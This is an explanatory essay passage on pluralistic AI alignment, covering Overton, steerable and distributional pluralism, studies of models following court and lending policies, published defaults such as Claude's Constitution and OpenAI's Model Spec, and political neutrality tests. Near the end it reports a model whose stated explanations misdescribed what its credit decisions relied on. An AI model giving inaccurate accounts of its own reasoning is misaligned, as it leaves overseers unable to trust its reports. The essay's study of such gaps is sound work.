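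All these sliders depend on people being able to trade one value against another. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that many philosophers deny this is possible. The editor who couldn't rank two poems might find no setting that fits their judgment.

### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues also distinguish three possible meanings of a *pluralistic* model. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

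- *Overton pluralism* means presenting all the reasonable answers, such as expanding broadly, expanding with exemptions and keeping the current access. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
- *Steerable pluralism* means following a stated perspective, such as giving priority to people with limited mobility.
- *Distributional pluralism* means giving each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 50, 30 and 20 percent of residents hold the three views, the model gives them in those proportions.

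Overton pluralism suits advice, where the user can weigh the answers, but someone has to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if it has suggestive but inconclusive evidence or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. A low threshold lets in views with hardly any support and creates a false balance, so Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has. They note that models were poor at this.

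In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small models to present several perspectives without being told to. A response earned up to 1.5 points for covering a reference list of views, up to 0.3 for keeping its views distinct from one another and up to 0.2 for its format. A program matched each view in the response with at most one view on the list, so rewording a popular view earned no extra points.

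After this training, a model with three billion parameters passed a coverage threshold on 78.9 percent of test questions. Before it, the same model had passed on 31.5 percent when the prompt asked for several perspectives, and the much larger GPT-5.4 passed on 52.4 percent with such a prompt. GPT-5.4 scored higher on a separate benchmark, 0.441 to 0.359, so part of the gain was specific to the kind of data used in training. Without the distinctness reward, the model produced longer and longer responses to cover more of the list.

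Wu and Bodhwani argue that researchers should measure *validity*, the share of the listed views that people hold, as well as coverage. Suppose residents hold four views about the car park, and a model lists six, of which three match. Its coverage is 3/4 and its validity is 1/2. Validity matters because a councillor who reads the list may reasonably assume that somebody in the town holds each view. Fu and colleagues' reward doesn't penalise an invented view as long as it differs from the others. Their reference lists also came from a language model, although people reviewed them.

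Steerable pluralism suits an organisation that already has a policy. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) tested whether models could follow one. They estimated how much weight the European Court of Human Rights gave to each of 45 case features in 1,000 decisions on the right to a fair trial. They did the same for ten models and compared each model's weights with the court's on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (the same pattern). Without guidance, the models scored between −0.21 and 0.84. When given a description of the court's weights, eight of the ten moved closer to the court, and the model that had started lowest rose to about 0.70.

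The method largely failed on a German lender's old credit decisions. Five models started between −0.25 and 0.06, and none got above 0.21 in any condition. They gave more weight to ordinary signs of risk, such as the state of the applicant's current account, but four of the five gave less weight to whether the applicant was a foreign worker, which the lender had taken into account. The models may have resisted a discriminatory policy or been unable to follow the policy at all. Their decisions were right only 44 to 54 percent of the time, when guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time, so the task may have been too hard for them.

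These results also matter for organisations that state no policy. Before receiving any guidance, the five models rated from 5.5 to 68 percent of applicants as good risks, depending on the model, although they saw the same cases and were about equally inaccurate. A lender that chooses a model for its price is therefore also choosing a lending policy, probably without knowing it.

Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating a survey. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to questionnaires about values and personality before and after the models were trained to follow instructions and preferences. In nearly all comparisons, the answers were further from human answers after training. Skobelev and colleagues found that training a model on a population's own answers can bring its answers close to that population's again.

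Someone still has to choose which population the model should match, and a good overall match can hide large errors about groups within it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, an option is preferred by 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of another group of equal size. A model that swaps the two percentages still matches the overall figure of 50 percent but misrepresents both groups. For a decision about a single car park, matching the population amounts to a lottery weighted by public opinion.

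### Publishing a default

Even when questions, a shortlist and a slider are all available, most requests will involve none of them, so the default still matters. A developer can at least state the intended default.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models. Anthropic uses the document in training and treats it as the final authority over its other guidance. The company warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document, and promises to be open about the differences, for example in the reports it publishes with new models.

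OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which contains a *chain of command* that puts OpenAI's instructions first, then those of developers who build products on the model, then the user's. OpenAI said of one edition that developers and users can override most of the guidelines, within limits set by the company's rules. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists assuming an objective point of view and presenting perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum among the rules that users can change. Under such rules, a councillor who asks about the car park should get an objective account by default, but she can ask for a speech in favour of the flats.

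A model asked to be "objective" should give the true number of homes and avoid pushing its own opinion. That instruction doesn't settle whether the account should begin with the homes or the lost open space, or whether a poem should rhyme.

On political subjects, Anthropic has tried to make its default more specific. It wants Claude to treat opposing views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. In *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026), it wrote that people should get comprehensive, accurate and balanced responses. Anthropic also released a test that uses thousands of prompts covering hundreds of political stances. By its own measurement, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more even-handed than GPT-5 and Llama 4, and about level with Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Other developers can repeat the test, so this claim is easier to check than most claims about fairness.

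Equal treatment works best when a question has two established sides. Somebody has to decide which views count as opposing, and whether a view held by one resident in fifty deserves as much depth as one held by half the town. If a survey had settled whether the soil is contaminated, giving both answers equal depth would also be a mistake.

Critics have raised concerns about how open such documents are. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany objects that Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for Claude, whereas OpenAI says it wrote the Model Spec mainly for people. The essay *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* points out that the document doesn't say who has to approve changes to it. Users can therefore read the default but have no stated way to influence it.

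### A government rule on neutrality

A government can also try to set the default. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in AI models bought by the US government. Feedbagel's *Anthropic Details Efforts to Make Claude AI Politically Even-Handed* reports that the order applies only to government agencies, but that companies' changes in response will probably also reach products for the general public. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicised its work on even-handedness as the administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI", though the timing doesn't show that one caused the other.

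Suppose an agency asks a model for a short summary of the consultants' report on the flats. Truth-seeking rules out a false number of homes, but it doesn't choose between the three earlier summaries, which were all true. Neutrality would have to make that choice, and an official could test for it in several ways:

- The summary gives equal space to the case for the flats and the case against them.
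- It gives space in proportion to public support, so that the opponents, who were 130 of the 200 residents who replied, get 65 percent.
- It describes the flats in the same manner as it would describe a park with the same amount of support.
- The model's summaries favour each side equally often across many requests.

A summary can pass one of these tests and fail another. A model could pass the last one by writing only one-sided summaries and alternating the side, which would mislead every reader who saw just one. An agency that enforces neutrality therefore has to pick a test, which then serves as its rule for making trade-offs. Sorensen and colleagues concede that even a pluralistic answer may never be completely neutral, and claim only that it can be fairer than an answer that gives a single view.

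### The methods on the car park

| Method | What somebody has to supply | What the council gets |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Two comparisons, such as A with C and then the winner with B | Its favourite plan, if it has one |
| Shortlist | A rule for choosing the plans to show | Any plan on the list |
| Weighted slider | A weight on homes | A above 0.5, B below it, never C |
| Inequality slider | A value of *k* | C above about 0.4; A and B tie below it |
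| Overton pluralism | A threshold for reasonable views | A description of all three plans, with no decision |
| Steerable pluralism | A perspective, such as "put homes first" | A |
| Distributional pluralism | A population and its opinions | A random plan, in proportion to those opinions |
| Published default | A rule, such as "most homes with at least 5 points of green space" | C, unless the council overrides the rule |

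These methods work well together. A system could follow the published default, show the two plans it rejected and ask a question only if the council is unsure. Similarly, an assistant could write the harbour poem and add a one-line offer to write an unrhymed one instead, which takes a second to read and shows the user that there was a choice.

### Whether this shifts the work to users

People use assistants to save effort, and an assistant that replies with five questions and a list of options seems to hand the work back. Bose and colleagues' results partly support this complaint. Assuming average preferences achieved 72 to 82 percent of what complete knowledge would have, so a good default will often be enough. A question is worth asking if the chance that the answer changes the output, multiplied by the improvement, outweighs the nuisance. Asking is rarely worthwhile for a toaster but very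 likely worthwhile for a building that will stand for sixty years.

Some of the work also belongs to the user. The council can reasonably expect the system to calculate drainage costs, discard dominated plans and shorten eighty pages to one. But an assistant that quietly decided how much open space the town should lose would be making a decision that residents elected the council to make.

The complaint is stronger when it concerns who is able to make the effort. A council with a planning department can examine a shortlist and test a slider, while a volunteer group opposing the scheme may accept the first answer it gets. People who don't know what to ask for, like the student who had never heard of the Pell Grant, depend on the default or on the AI asking them a good question.

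### Values in every shortlist and default

A more basic objection, and a correct one, is that none of these methods is neutral. In Bose and colleagues' experiment, the researchers removed any quality that fewer than three users wanted, so a rare concern could never come up in a question. A slider covers only the qualities that a developer chose to score, an Overton list includes only answers that pass a threshold, and a published default is still a preference, though an open one. Even if residents choose who draws up the shortlist, somebody has to decide who counts as a resident.

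This means no one can claim to have removed value judgements from the output, but an open rule is still better than a hidden one. Residents have nothing specific to dispute if the system only proposes flats. Once it publishes the rule in the last row of the table, they can ask for a higher minimum of green space and see how many fewer homes would be built, though they may still lose the argument.

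Openness also requires the system to follow the rule it states, and its own explanations are weak evidence that it does. In the credit study, Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8 percent of cases, although the models' decisions depended on it less, on average, than the lender's had. The council could check by giving the system a hundred invented sites with known scores and seeing whether its recommended plans follow the published rule.
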